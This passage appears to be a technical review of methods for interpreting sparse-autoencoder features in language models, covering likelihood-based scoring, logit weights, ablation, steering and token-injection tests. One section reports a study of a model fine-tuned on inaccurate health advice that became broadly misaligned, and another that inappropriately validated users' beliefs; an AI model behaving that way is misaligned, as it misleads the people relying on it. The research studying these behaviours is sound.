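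No published experiment separates these causes. A simple test would be to keep only the terms for tokens on which the feature is active and see whether agreement with human ratings improves. For features that predict the next token, the terms to keep would instead be those for the tokens immediately after the ones on which the feature is active.

The human ratings aren't a perfect standard either. They measure how well an explanation fits particular excerpts, whereas an AUROC measures how well it separates activating from non-activating text. An explanation could fit every excerpt and still be far too broad. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" fits every activating passage but also covers "bus stop". This mistake would rarely lower the automated scores, because randomly chosen non-activating passages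 seldom contain "stop".

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) provides a partial check with a different human task, in which people try to find the one text that doesn't activate the feature among several that do. Over 56 features, their accuracy correlated more strongly with fuzzing (0.69) than with detection (0.50), which again favours fuzzing. The comparison didn't include surprisal scoring.

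### Grading the text instead

Templeton and colleagues had already stopped using likelihoods when they turned to abstract features in 2024. They gave Claude 3 Opus a feature's description and text with the activating token highlighted, and asked it to grade how well they matched, from 0 to 3. A 0 means the description is irrelevant to the whole context. A 1 means it is only vaguely related, or related to text far from the highlight. A 2 means it loosely fits the highlighted text or fits the words nearby, and a 3 means it cleanly identifies the highlighted text.

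Templeton and colleagues graded roughly 1,000 activations for each of four features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and plotted the grades against activation strength. Strong activations all matched the descriptions closely. Specificity fell at weaker activations, as it did for the Arabic feature of Bricken and colleagues. For example, the bridge feature also activated weakly on other bridges and tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues chose these four features because they were easy to interpret, but they also graded a random selection and found SAE features significantly more specific than neurons.

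The name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" may still mislead. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical reading of the paper, points out that most of the feature's activations are unrelated to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that the strongest activations have the most influence on the model's behaviour, which is also the argument for weighting a histogram by activation.

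Unlike a character model, a rubric can handle any description that a language model understands. It also uses the highlighted token, which surprisal scoring doesn't. But Claude graded only text on which the feature was active, so the grades don't measure sensitivity. They also aren't compared with a measured baseline. The description "English text" would fit nearly every activation of an English-language feature, and only the judge's idea of a clean match would keep its grade down. In surprisal scoring, the same description would hardly change the predictions for most English text, so its information value would stay close to zero. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) addresses the problem by instructing its judge to grade an explanation's specificity from 1 to 5 and to be conservative about vague descriptions such as "important words".

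### Later uses of model probabilities

Delphi, EleutherAI's software library, still supports surprisal scoring, but the standard example in its documentation, *Automated Interpretability*, uses detection. More recent papers tend to use the other methods. For example, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) evaluates explanations with simulation and with a language model as judge.

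*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the probabilities a model assigns to an answer. The model reads a description of the feature and an excerpt, then predicts whether the feature fires. The excerpt's score is the log odds of "Yes" over "No". As in surprisal scoring, an AUROC then measures how well the scores separate active from inactive excerpts. The log odds preserve the model's degree of confidence, which a plain yes or no would discard, and the model doesn't have to predict the excerpt itself. The negative examples also include harder ones, in which a feature with a similar direction was active.

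Instead of calculating p(x | z), one can sample from it by having a model write text from the explanation and then testing the feature on that text, as Puri and colleagues do in *FADE*. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a feature that Neuronpedia described as web development instructions. Text written from that description didn't activate the feature at all, while text written from a narrower description, about the programming language Dart, activated it strongly. However, this method can miss part of what a feature responds to. In EleutherAI's example, a model might write only sentences with "don't stop", so the feature would never be tested on "won't stop".

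Paulo and colleagues also reverse the conditional probability in their intervention scoring. This method measures how much more probable an explanation becomes when it follows text that the model generated with the feature artificially changed.

### The same ratio for words in a prompt

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use a log-likelihood ratio to find out which words in a prompt led to a model's response. The calculation closely resembles an information value, but it attributes an output to parts of the input and involves no features. For a prompt p and a response r, the score of the token at position i is

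Aᵢ = log [P(r | p) / P(r | p without the value of token i)].

The denominator keeps the position but treats its token as unknown. Deleting the token would instead test a shorter and possibly ungrammatical prompt. To calculate the denominator, Shilpika and colleagues try every token v in the vocabulary at position i and take a weighted average:

Σᵥ P(r | p with v at position i) × P(v | the rest of the prompt).

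A language model doesn't directly provide the second factor, because "the rest of the prompt" includes words after position i. By Bayes' rule, the factor equals the probability of v given the earlier words, times the probability of the later words given v and the earlier words, divided by the sum of these products over the vocabulary.

For example, suppose the response has a probability of 0.2 with the original token and an average of 0.02 with the alternatives. If the original token has a probability of 0.01 given the rest of the prompt, the denominator is 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.02, or 0.0218, and the score is +2.2. If the token's probability is 0.5 instead, the denominator is 0.11 and the score falls to +0.6, although the response depends on the token just as much.

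The average always includes the original token, so the ratio can't exceed 1/P(token | the rest of the prompt). This is the same kind of ceiling as 1/P(context) for the proxy score. A token with a probability of 0.95 can't score above about 0.05. Shilpika and colleagues found that tokens with scores near zero usually had few plausible replacements, and the ceiling explains at least part of this pattern. A low score may mean that the token was irrelevant to the response, or only that the other tokens already made it predictable.

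A negative score means that other plausible tokens would, on average, have made the response more likely. Tests on eight small models and seven prompts included a prompt that asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct when the Cassini space probe was launched. In that prompt, the token "age", the second half of "Passage", had a negative score, and the model's answer was garbled. The probabilities favoured "entence" in place of "age". When the researchers changed "Passage" to "Sentence", the model gave a more coherent answer.

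The scores were in most cases better than or close to those of five other attribution methods on standard measures of faithfulness to the model's behaviour. They require a lot of computation because the model has to process a separate version of the prompt for every vocabulary entry at every position. Shilpika and colleagues suggest that trying only the most probable replacements would reduce the computation.

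## How a feature changes the probabilities of the next token

The tokens that a feature makes more likely to come next can differ from the tokens it is active on, as they do for the Hebrew feature A/1/1016. Bricken and colleagues describe another example from their smallest dictionary, A/0/341, which is most active on "the" in mathematical text and raises the probability of words such as "denominator" and "latter". It is also active on "special" and "this", which fits a feature that predicts the rest of a noun phrase better than one that detects the word "the".

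A feature's effect on the output is useful evidence because the SAE isn't trained on it. A feature could reflect a pattern in the text that the model never uses. But if a feature that is active on Arabic also makes Arabic tokens more likely, the model is probably using the feature to predict Arabic.

### Logit weights

A feature's logit weight for a token is the amount by which one unit of activation directly raises or lowers that token's logit. In a one-layer model, where this effect is nearly linear, the weights are a product of matrices:

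w = d · W_down · N · W_U

Here d is the feature's direction, W_down holds the MLP's output weights, and W_U is the unembedding matrix, which converts the final vector into logits. N is a linear approximation of layer normalisation, a step that subtracts the vector's mean and rescales it. The result has one weight w_t for each token t, and an activation of a adds a·w_t to that token's logit. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between these weights matter. Bricken and colleagues shift the weights w_t so that each feature's median weight is zero.

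They then draw a histogram of the weights, coloured by proxy score. Unlike the histogram of activations, it counts each vocabulary token once, however often the token occurs in the data. For the Arabic feature, most tokens have weights near zero. A much smaller group with high weights consists of Arabic characters and the bytes used to encode them, especially D8 and D9, the first bytes of many Arabic letters. The DNA feature's highest weights all belong to combinations of nucleotide letters, such as "AGT" and "GCC".

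The base64 feature also has a group of base64 tokens on the right, but the transition is more gradual. Many base64 tokens are common in other text, so knowing that the text is base64 raises their probability less. A random two-character base64 token has a probability of about 1 in 4,096. If "fr" is one in 100,000 tokens in the dataset, it is 24 times as likely in base64 text. If "zf" is one in 10 million, it is 2,400 times as likely, so "zf" should get a higher weight.

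Logit weights can also distinguish features with similar activations. Two of the base64 features in A/1 predict largely the same tokens, but the one that is active on digits gives other digits much lower weights. This is correct because the tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so another digit is unlikely to come next.

The large group around zero is mostly noise. The activations of the two transformers' Arabic features have a correlation of 0.91, but their logit weights have a correlation of only 0.23, because the small weights of thousands of irrelevant tokens don't match. Bricken and colleagues attribute these small weights to interference between features in superposition. In the most extreme case, A/1/3949 and B/1/3321, the activations have a correlation of 0.98 and the logit weights have a negative correlation. Both features are active on "pone", an abbreviation of the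 journal name PLOS ONE in citations such as "pone.0082392", and both predict the full stop that follows, which is the only token with a high weight in both models.

To check whether explanations based on activations also describe the output, the researchers gave Anthropic's Claude an explanation and a token, and asked whether the feature should make that token more likely. Half of the tokens had the feature's top logit weights, and the other half were random. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

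### Switching a feature off

A high logit weight doesn't guarantee a noticeable effect on a token's probability. The activations may be too small, the feature may be active only where other features make the same tokens extremely unlikely, or the approximation of layer normalisation could be poor. Bricken and colleagues therefore measure the effect by ablating the feature, or setting it to zero. They process a passage up to the MLP layer, calculate the feature's activation at every position, subtract that activation times the feature's direction from the MLP vector, and run the rest of the model. They then record the change in each token's log-likelihood.

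A feature's effect appears one position after its activation. If a feature is active on B in the sequence A, B, C, ablating it changes the prediction of C. Readers will misread the result if they expect the highlighted token to be the affected one.

In one short Arabic passage, A/1/3450 was active on every token. Ablating it made all the Arabic tokens less likely and a full stop more likely. Passages with weaker activations showed the same pattern, but the effects were smaller. The only tokens that the feature made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. Some of this is unavoidable because probabilities sum to one, so raising the probabilities of all the Arabic tokens lowers the probability of a full stop even when it is the correct next token.

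Ablation measures what a feature contributes when everything else stays in place. If several Arabic features each provide enough evidence to predict Arabic, removing any one of them may change the prediction very little, even though removing them all would ruin it.

### Holding a feature on

For the opposite test, Bricken and colleagues fix a feature's activation at a high value, which they call pinning, and let the model generate text. For the Arabic feature, A/1/3450, they used a prompt with an obvious continuation, the numbers from 1 to 10 separated by commas, and pinned the feature at the highest activation they had observed. They report that text generated this way matches their interpretations of the features.

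Pinning shows that a feature can produce an effect by itself, in a context that gives no other reason to expect Arabic. But the Arabic feature would hardly ever be maximally active on a list of numbers in normal use, so ablation on real text is better evidence of what the feature usually does.

### When logits act as likelihood ratios

Bricken and colleagues don't derive their intuition that features "will be incentivized to track log-likelihoods", but the softmax function shows where it comes from.

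Let p₀(t) be the probability of token t without the feature. With activation a, the probability becomes

p(t) = p₀(t) exp(a·w_t) / Σᵥ p₀(v) exp(a·w_v).

The feature multiplies each token's probability by exp(a·w_t), and the denominator makes the probabilities sum to one again. Learning that the text belongs to a certain context should also multiply each token's probability by a factor:

P(t | context) = P(t) × [P(t | context) / P(t)].

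The two updates are the same if p₀(t) equals P(t) and

a·w_t = log [P(t | context) / P(t)].

The right side is the proxy score of a single token. A feature whose logit weights are proportional to these scores can therefore, with the right activation, turn the model's general prediction into the correct one for the context. This is also why Bricken and colleagues could expect tokens with high proxy scores to have high logit weights.

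The activation itself should depend on how strongly the preceding text favours the context. Suppose that Arabic passages contain only Arabic tokens, that no other passages contain any, and that the feature has a weight of 1 for Arabic tokens and 0 for all others. The log odds that the next token is Arabic are then

log odds without the feature + a.

By Bayes' rule, evidence of L nats for Arabic against other text should add L to these log odds. The best activation is exactly L, so the intuition is right in this idealised case. However, the relevant ratio is Turing's weight of evidence, while the proxy uses the ratio against the whole dataset.

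### Where more evidence stops helping

However much evidence accumulates, the probability that a passage is Arabic cannot exceed 1. If the base rate is 0.13%, 6.6 nats of evidence raise the probability to about 50%, and 10 nats raise it to about 97%. Once the model assigns a probability close to 1, further evidence should barely change its predictions.

Suppose, more realistically, that 90% of the tokens in an Arabic passage are Arabic and the rest are marks shared with other languages, such as spaces and full stops. Arabic passages make up 0.13% of the data, and no other passages contain Arabic tokens. The table gives the best prediction for different amounts of evidence. The fourth column is the amount to add to the logits of Arabic tokens, and the last is the proxy score calculated from exact probabilities.

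| Evidence for Arabic (nats) | Probability of an Arabic passage | Best probability of an Arabic token next | Best addition to Arabic logits | Exact proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13% | 0.12% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 2.3% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 6.6 | 49% | 44% | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 97% | 87% | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| 15 | 99.98% | 90% | 8.9 | 6.6 |

The best addition matches the evidence at first and then levels off at 8.9 nats. A feature that kept tracking the evidence would make the model overconfident. At 15 nats, it would give the shared marks a total probability of 0.03% instead of 10%, which would worsen the prediction by an average of 0.5 nats per token. Even in the idealised case with no shared marks, training would put little pressure on the activation to rise further, because going from 97% to certainty improves the log-likelihood of an Arabic token by only 0.03 nats.

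An exact proxy score also levels off, but the DNA and base64 scores that Bricken and colleagues calculated keep rising with each token. An ideal DNA feature would therefore stop rising with its proxy partway through a long sequence. Bricken and colleagues used only the sign of the DNA score, so this mismatch doesn't count against the feature.

The intuition also concerns the language model's training, which rewards good predictions. The SAE's training doesn't, so a single SAE feature may not have the activation that would be best for prediction. Other parts of the model also contribute to the same logits. If the preceding token alone already makes Arabic likely, the feature only needs to supply the difference.

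Where the Arabic feature is barely active, 25% of the tokens are Arabic, which corresponds to 5.5 nats of evidence for Arabic relative to the base rate. At activations above 5, the figure is 98%, or 10.5 nats. The feature seems to stay off until there are several nats of evidence and then become stronger as the evidence grows. If its activation were proportional to the evidence, a barely active feature would mean almost no evidence. The SAE's sparsity penalty, which discourages small activations, could produce this threshold. But two figures from an imperfect proxy can't show whether activation increases linearly with evidence above it.

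Adding logits can also underestimate a token's probability when two contexts interact. Suppose one feature responds to "the" and another to physics. Adding their contributions to the logits multiplies their effects on each token's probability. If "the" makes "Lagrangian" 5 times as likely and physics makes it 50 times as likely, together they make it 250 times as likely before the probabilities are rescaled. The true factor after "the" in a physics text may be larger. Bricken and colleagues suggest this is one reason their dictionaries contain separate features for "the" in different subjects. A feature for "the" in texts about gravitation and field theory can more sharply predict next tokens such as "gauge", "Lagrangian" or "spacetime".

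### Steering as a shift in log odds

The same arithmetic appears in work on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. Park, Choe and Veitch formalised the hypothesis in 2023. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, they connected the use of a direction to detect a concept in the model's activations with its use to change the model's output.

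In their setup, the probability of a next token y after a text x is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)), where λ(x) is the model's final vector for the text and γ(y) is the token's unembedding vector. Moving λ(x) by m along a direction d changes the log odds of "queen" against "king" by

m d · (γ(queen) − γ(king)),

whatever the text is. The product d · γ(y) is therefore a logit weight, and m plays the role of the activation.

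A direction for one concept should also not affect other concepts. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates this as a requirement that moving along the direction does not change the other concepts' probabilities. Real directions don't always meet this requirement. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a model towards sadness also affected its measured belief in anger.

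Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested whether steering really shifts log odds by a constant amount. Steering means adding a vector to the model's activations while it runs. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 example answers consistent with a persona, such as a psychopathic one, then measured the probability that it would answer a new yes-or-no question in the same way. They also steered the model with the difference between its average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. Their formula for the log odds of the persona is

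a·m + b + γN^(1−α),

where m is the strength of the steering and N is the number of examples. The other letters are constants that they fit to the data. Steering adds a fixed amount per unit of strength regardless of the prompt, so they interpret it as changing the model's prior belief. The examples provide evidence, but each adds less than the one before.

The predicted probabilities correlated with the measured ones at 0.98 on average for steering strengths not used in the fitting. The formula also predicted how many examples it takes for the persona to become the more likely behaviour, with a correlation of 0.97. The effect on the probability is S-shaped, as the softmax implies, because a constant shift in log odds changes the probability most when it is near 50%.

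This is good evidence that log odds are additive within a limited range. The pattern broke down when the steering was too strong, and steering had no clear effect on some models, including phi-4-mini-instruct. The formula also describes averages over many prompts rather than single answers. Bigelow and colleagues did not test SAE features. Pinning a feature resembles their steering because it adds the same vector in every context. A feature's natural activation varies with the text, so it can carry evidence.

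### Scoring explanations of a feature's effects

Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that made the model produce words related to reputation but had no simple explanation in terms of its input. They call this an output feature. Its effect is easy to describe, but explaining what activates it would require working out everything that leads the model to expect such words.

They evaluate descriptions of effects with intervention scoring. The model continues a set of prompts normally, then continues them again with the feature's activation increased. Another language model estimates the probability of the explanation z after each text, and the score is the average of

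log p(z | text with the intervention) − log p(z | text without it).

If the explanation "reputation" has a probability of 0.0001 after the normal text and 0.002 after the altered text, that pair contributes log 20, or 3.0 nats.

For each feature, Paulo and colleagues took 40 passages in which it was active and cut each one off at the first active token to make a prompt. They gave a small Llama model ten of these prompts, along with the next tokens that the intervention made more likely, and the model wrote an explanation of the feature. They used the other 30 prompts to score the explanation, with continuations of up to eight tokens.

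A strong enough intervention can make almost any feature look interpretable by forcing the model to repeat the same output. The researchers therefore adjusted each intervention until it changed the next-token probabilities by a set amount of KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. At equal strength, SAE features scored higher than random directions, and they scored higher with their own explanations than with explanations of other features.

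At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, which test whether an explanation identifies the active tokens. Paulo and colleagues conclude that features with poor input explanations can often be explained by their effects. The reputation feature is an example. The correlation is weaker evidence, because each feature had two different explanations, one for each score, and because the correlation largely disappeared in early layers and in layer 41.

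The choice of prompts may also contribute to the negative correlation. If a feature responds to Arabic and promotes Arabic, a prompt that ends at its first active token will probably continue in Arabic even without the intervention. The explanation "Arabic" is then likely after the text generated with the intervention and the text generated without it, so the feature gets a low intervention score even though it has an obvious effect. Prompts unrelated to the feature, like the numbers used for pinning, would avoid this problem.

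### How many features predict particular tokens

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), Liu and Deng compare two lists of tokens for each feature. They multiply the feature's encoder weights by the model's input embeddings to find tokens that should activate it, and its output direction by the unembedding matrix to find tokens it should promote. They count a feature as token-related if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and embeddings, and its effect is concentrated on a few tokens.

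By this definition, an average of 24% of the features in each layer of Gemma 2 2B directly predict a coherent group of output tokens, and 26% in Gemma 2 9B. These figures depend heavily on the three thresholds. Liu and Deng set each one at the median for a layer two thirds of the way through the model, so half of that layer's features pass each criterion. If the criteria were independent, one eighth of the layer's features would pass all three. Another reasonable definition could therefore give a share other than a quarter.

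The differences between layers are more reliable, because they stayed much the same under different thresholds. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in the first layers predict output tokens, but more than half do in the last. The share that recognise input tokens starts high and becomes negligible after the first third of the model. In Gemma, which uses the same embeddings for input and output, both shares are high at the two ends of the model and lower in the middle.

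To check the predicted effects, Liu and Deng ablated 100 token-related features in each of several layers and measured the change in the logit of each feature's top token. They compared each feature with another that was active at the same position and had a vector of similar length. The token-related feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, with median logit changes of 0.8 to 7.1, versus 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. A difference in this direction is unsurprising because the token-related features were selected for their concentrated weights, but it shows that later layers don't simply cancel the direct effect. The test used only the text that activated each feature most strongly, so the effects may be smaller on other text.

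A feature without clear logit weights can still affect the output through later layers. Liu and Deng also found features that strongly influence which earlier positions the next layer attends to. Logit weights can't show this kind of effect, which doesn't exist in a one-layer model.

### Attributing behaviour to features

In a large model, ablating every feature separately takes too much computation. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe a cheaper approximation that they used at OpenAI with an SAE of about 2 million features. They want to know how much the log-loss of a response, which is its negative log-likelihood, would increase if a feature's direction in the activations were reset to its average value. Instead of performing the ablation, they estimate the change from the gradient g of the log-loss:

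change in log-loss ≈ −(g · d) × ((x − x̄) · d).

Here x is the activation vector, x̄ is its average over many prompts, and d is the feature's direction. The estimate is large and positive if x contains more of d than average and adding more would make the response more likely. One gradient calculation gives estimates for all features.

The approximation assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant as the feature returns to its average, and it fails when a prediction is already nearly certain. Suppose a feature adds 10 nats to the logits of all Arabic tokens and raises their total probability from 0.13% to 97%. Removing it would lower the log-likelihood of an Arabic token by 6.6 nats. But at 97% the gradient is only about 0.034 per nat, so the linear estimate of the drop is 0.34 nats.

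Bricken and colleagues use a different shortcut when comparing features in their two models. They multiply the activation by the logit weight of the token that comes next, which gives 10 nats in this example. This product overestimates the effect because it leaves out the softmax denominator.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied their attribution method to a model trained to give inaccurate health information, which had also become misaligned in other ways. They took 35 prompts to which the model sometimes gave aligned answers and sometimes misaligned ones, and picked the 100 features whose attribution differed most between the two kinds of answer. For comparison, they also picked the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. They then steered models with each feature separately and had GPT-5 grade the results. More of the features picked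 by attribution could increase or reduce misalignment. The same was true for a second model that sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately. Part of attribution's advantage could come from the data, since only the attribution method compared different answers to the same prompt.

One feature had the highest attribution difference in both cases. Steering with it also caused the largest increases (53% for misalignment and 40% for undesirable validation) and produced provocative and aggressive text. The texts that activated it most were long political arguments and emotional public commentary, while the tokens it promoted included "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable" and "evil". Someone who looked only at the activating texts would have described it as a feature for political writing.

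## When the highlighted token is not what the feature represents

Researchers usually display a feature by highlighting the tokens on which it is active. The highlight shows where the activation occurs but not what caused it, since earlier text can contribute. A highlighted token is compatible with at least four readings of the feature:

- The feature responds to the token itself. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, describe the first 21 features of a public SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. Nine of them respond to one token, such as "Pier" or "told".
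- The feature responds to the token in a certain context. Bricken and colleagues call these "token in context" features. Their feature for "the" in texts about physics is one.
- The feature responds to earlier text. Another of the 21 features is active on the token that follows "sorry" or "apologize".
- The feature marks what should come next. Dooms and Wilhelm found one in an SAE of their own that is active at the ends of sentences and makes ".", "," and "and" more likely. Its top examples include the phrases "grill pan", "card set" and "control board", which have little in common except that a sentence could end there.

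### Why a score for each token cannot separate them

A per-token score gives every occurrence of a token the same value, regardless of context. Suppose a sample of a million tokens contains "the" 50,000 times, and three features are each active on 1,000 of those occurrences and on nothing else. The first is active on "the" in physics texts, the second shortly after an apology, and the third where a superlative such as "best" is likely to follow. Each is active on 2% of the occurrences of "the" and on 0.1% of all tokens, so all three have the same PMI with "the", ln 20 or about 3.0. A feature active on a random 1,000 occurrences of "the" and on nothing else would have the same PMI.

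A proxy score for physics also fails if it uses single tokens. "The" is about as common in physics as elsewhere, so its score is close to zero, while "Lagrangian" gets a high score. The feature for "the" in physics is active only in physics text, but every token it is active on would score close to zero.

Bricken and colleagues score strings, which can include earlier tokens, but this solves only part of the problem. Even if a score perfectly identified all 20,000 physics tokens in the sample, the feature would have a specificity of 100% but a sensitivity of only 5%, and its correlation with the score would be about 0.22. It would look like a poor feature for physics when it is a perfect feature for something narrower.

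Features that predict what comes next are even harder to identify, because they have to respond to something in the text so far that predicts the next token. A feature that predicts the end of a sentence and a feature that represents complete noun phrases could be active on nearly the same tokens, and we would need to examine their effects on the output to tell them apart.

Experiments can separate most of these readings by changing the text. This table shows what each reading predicts.

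| The feature responds to | Token by itself | Token inserted into unrelated text | Share of activation on a few tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pier" | active | active | high |
| "the" in physics | inactive | inactive | high |
| the token after an apology | inactive | inactive | depends on how varied these tokens are |
| the likely end of a sentence | mostly inactive | mostly inactive | low |

### Running each token by itself

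Dooms and Wilhelm ran each token in GPT-2's vocabulary through the model, preceded only by a start-of-text marker. At layer 8, 76% of the SAE's features were active on at least one token in this setup. They also used these results to predict which tokens would activate each feature. Among the features that were active, the prediction matched the feature's top token for 39% and at least one of its tokens for 66%.

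They attribute this to the SAE's training data. Some short token sequences occur more than a million times as often as others, so an SAE can greatly reduce its average error by using features to reconstruct the common ones. This works because a token's activation vector often stays close to the one it has without context. In more than 20% of prompts, the vector at the last token was closer to that token's context-free vector than to any other token's, even in later layers.

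The 76% figure supports the claim that many features need no context to become active, but it doesn't show that 76% of features represent single tokens. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so a feature that was active at random on one in 10,000 would be active on about five of them, and the chance that it would be active on at least one is over 99%. Dooms and Wilhelm say that weak activations probably do not reflect a real signal, and they recommend a minimum threshold.

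A feature that responds to a single token could still represent a subject, because one token can be strong evidence for a subject. "Lagrangian" by itself makes it much more likely that the text is about physics, so a true physics feature should be active on it. The test can rule out that a feature needs context, but it can't distinguish a feature for a word from a feature for the context that the word suggests.

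Another of their tests measures how much context a feature needs. They took the passage that activated a feature most strongly and ran the model on only its last token, then its last two, and so on, until the activation reached 90% of its original value. A feature for "Pier" should need one token, while a feature for "the" in physics should need enough text to establish the subject. Features in layer 10 generally needed more tokens than features in layer 5 to activate at all.

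To leave more features free for context, Dooms and Wilhelm gave the SAE a stored vector v_t for each token t, which changes the reconstruction to

x ≈ b + v_t + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

The stored vector represents the token, so the features only need to represent what the context adds. In these "tokenized" SAEs, fewer than 5% of features were active on any single token by itself. The researchers also rated the complexity of 20 features from each of several SAEs, from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), without knowing which SAE they came from. The average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for one type of SAE. They call these ratings preliminary because the samples were small.

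The large drop in token features shows that their number depends on the SAE's design. The language model is the same in both cases and still represents the current token, but that information is now in the stored vectors instead of the features.

### Inserting top tokens into unrelated text

Token injection tests whether a token activates a feature when inserted into unrelated text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, applied it to features that seem to respond to reasoning. Researchers typically find such features by comparing text that works through a problem step by step with other text. But step-by-step text also uses words such as "wait", "but" and "let" more often, so a feature that represents one of these words could be mistaken for a reasoning feature.

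For each model and layer, Ma and colleagues took 1,000 reasoning passages and 1,000 passages of general web text, each 64 tokens long, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage. They then computed Cohen's d for each feature, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the pooled standard deviation. They took the 100 features with the largest d as candidates.

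They then ranked the tokens in the reasoning text by the feature's average activation on them, and inserted three tokens from the top ten into web text. They also inserted pairs and triplets of tokens that occur together. In all, they tested eight insertion methods on 500 passages each and classified every feature by the method that had the largest effect.

Averaged over the 14 main combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, the insertions had a large effect (d of at least 0.8) on 44% of the candidates, a medium effect on 12%, a small effect on 18% and a negligible effect on the remaining 26%. In individual combinations, the share with at least a small effect ranged from 45% to 90%.

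Choosing the best of eight methods hardly affects these results, because with 500 passages in each group, the standard error of d is about 0.06. Even the threshold for a small effect, 0.2, is more than three standard errors from zero. The effects vary between models. In Gemma 2 2B, an older model, only 1–2% of the candidates showed a large effect, and 44–57% showed a negligible one.

A feature can have a large d even when the inserted tokens activate it less strongly than reasoning text does. For layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, Ma and colleagues report activations for all the candidates together. Insertion raised the mean from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for reasoning text, but raised the median only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for reasoning text. Because the mean depends heavily on the largest activations, the two measures together are better evidence that tokens account for part of the response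 than that they account for all of it.

A defender of the reasoning interpretation could also argue that "wait" and "let" are evidence of reasoning, just as "Lagrangian" is evidence of physics. An ideal detector of reasoning text should become more active when three such words appear in a short passage. Ma and colleagues don't count a feature as a genuine reasoning feature if it responds to such phrases in non-reasoning text, so even this detector would fail. Their results are strong evidence against the claim that these features represent the reasoning process, but weaker evidence against the claim that they detect text in which reasoning is likely.

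### Concentration on a few tokens

Ma and colleagues also measured token concentration, the share of a feature's total activation that falls on its top 30 tokens. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 30% and 78% of the candidates had a concentration above one half.

The results don't support using concentration in place of token injection to save compute. Across all 14 combinations, the correlation between average concentration and the share of candidates that responded to inserted tokens is slightly negative, at about −0.2. Average concentration was lowest, at 0.40, for layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B on mathematical reasoning, yet 90% of the candidates responded. It was highest, at 0.71, for layer 27 of Gemma 3 12B on general questions, where only 64% responded.

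A feature's concentration and its response to inserting a token can disagree. A feature for "the" in physics has a concentration of 1, but inserting "the" into a recipe would not activate it. A feature for any mathematical symbol could have a low concentration because its activation is spread over many tokens, even though each symbol would activate it without context. High concentration with no response to insertion therefore suggests a token-in-context feature.

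### Counterexamples for the remaining features

Ma and colleagues gave up to 20 of the features with negligible effects in each combination to another language model, Gemini 3 Pro. It proposed an explanation of each feature, then tested the explanation by writing non-reasoning texts that should activate the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that should not activate it. A non-reasoning text counted as a counterexample if its activation was above half the feature's maximum on the original reasoning samples, and a paraphrase counted if its activation was below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind.

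None of the 248 features in the main results qualified as a genuine reasoning feature (the number of features is given as 153 in an appendix). For example, one feature was active on a description of packing fragile china, in which the narrator wraps the plates "separately" and the cups "individually", but inactive on a paraphrase of a calculation that had originally activated it.

These examples show that the features depend on how a text is written, but they less clearly rule out that the features represent reasoning. Packing china in a sensible order arguably requires planning, so the text about it may contain reasoning. Some paraphrases also change more than the wording. In one original, the writer decides to subtract Jane's stickers and then does so, whereas the paraphrase only explains that subtraction gives the answer. A feature for deciding on the next step could correctly be inactive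 on that paraphrase.

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might favour words over reasoning. Suppose a reasoning vector contains a fixed component of length a for a common cue such as "wait", plus a component of typical length b that varies from text to text and is spread evenly over n directions. With a sparsity penalty λ, the best code shrinks every coordinate by λ/2 and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. If a and b are both 1, λ is 0.4 and n is 100, the cue keeps 0.8 of its length. Each of the other coordinates is typically only about 0.1, so most of them become zero. Their theorem limits what survives of the varying component, measured by its expected squared length, to

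b² √(2/π) exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b).

In this example u is 2, so at most about 5% survives. The argument holds only if everything about reasoning except the cue varies randomly. If different examples of reasoning shared a direction of their own, the SAE would keep it just as easily as the cue.

### The same sentence in two alphabets

One can also test a feature by changing all the tokens in a text while keeping its meaning. The Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues found is also active on Farsi and Urdu, which suggests that it responds to the script rather than to one language. But texts in these languages also differ in their words and subjects. Serbian allows a cleaner comparison because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a program can convert one to the other without losing information.

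*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) recorded which SAE features of Gemma 3 27B were active at the final token of each of 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. The overlap between two sentences is the Jaccard index, the number of features active in both divided by the number active in either. The SAEs have about 10 to 20 active features per token, so the last column shows roughly how many features two sentences would share if each activated 15.

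| What differs | Sentences compared | Average overlap | Shared features out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| script | Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin | 0.73 | 13 |
| wording | English original and paraphrase | 0.63 | 12 |
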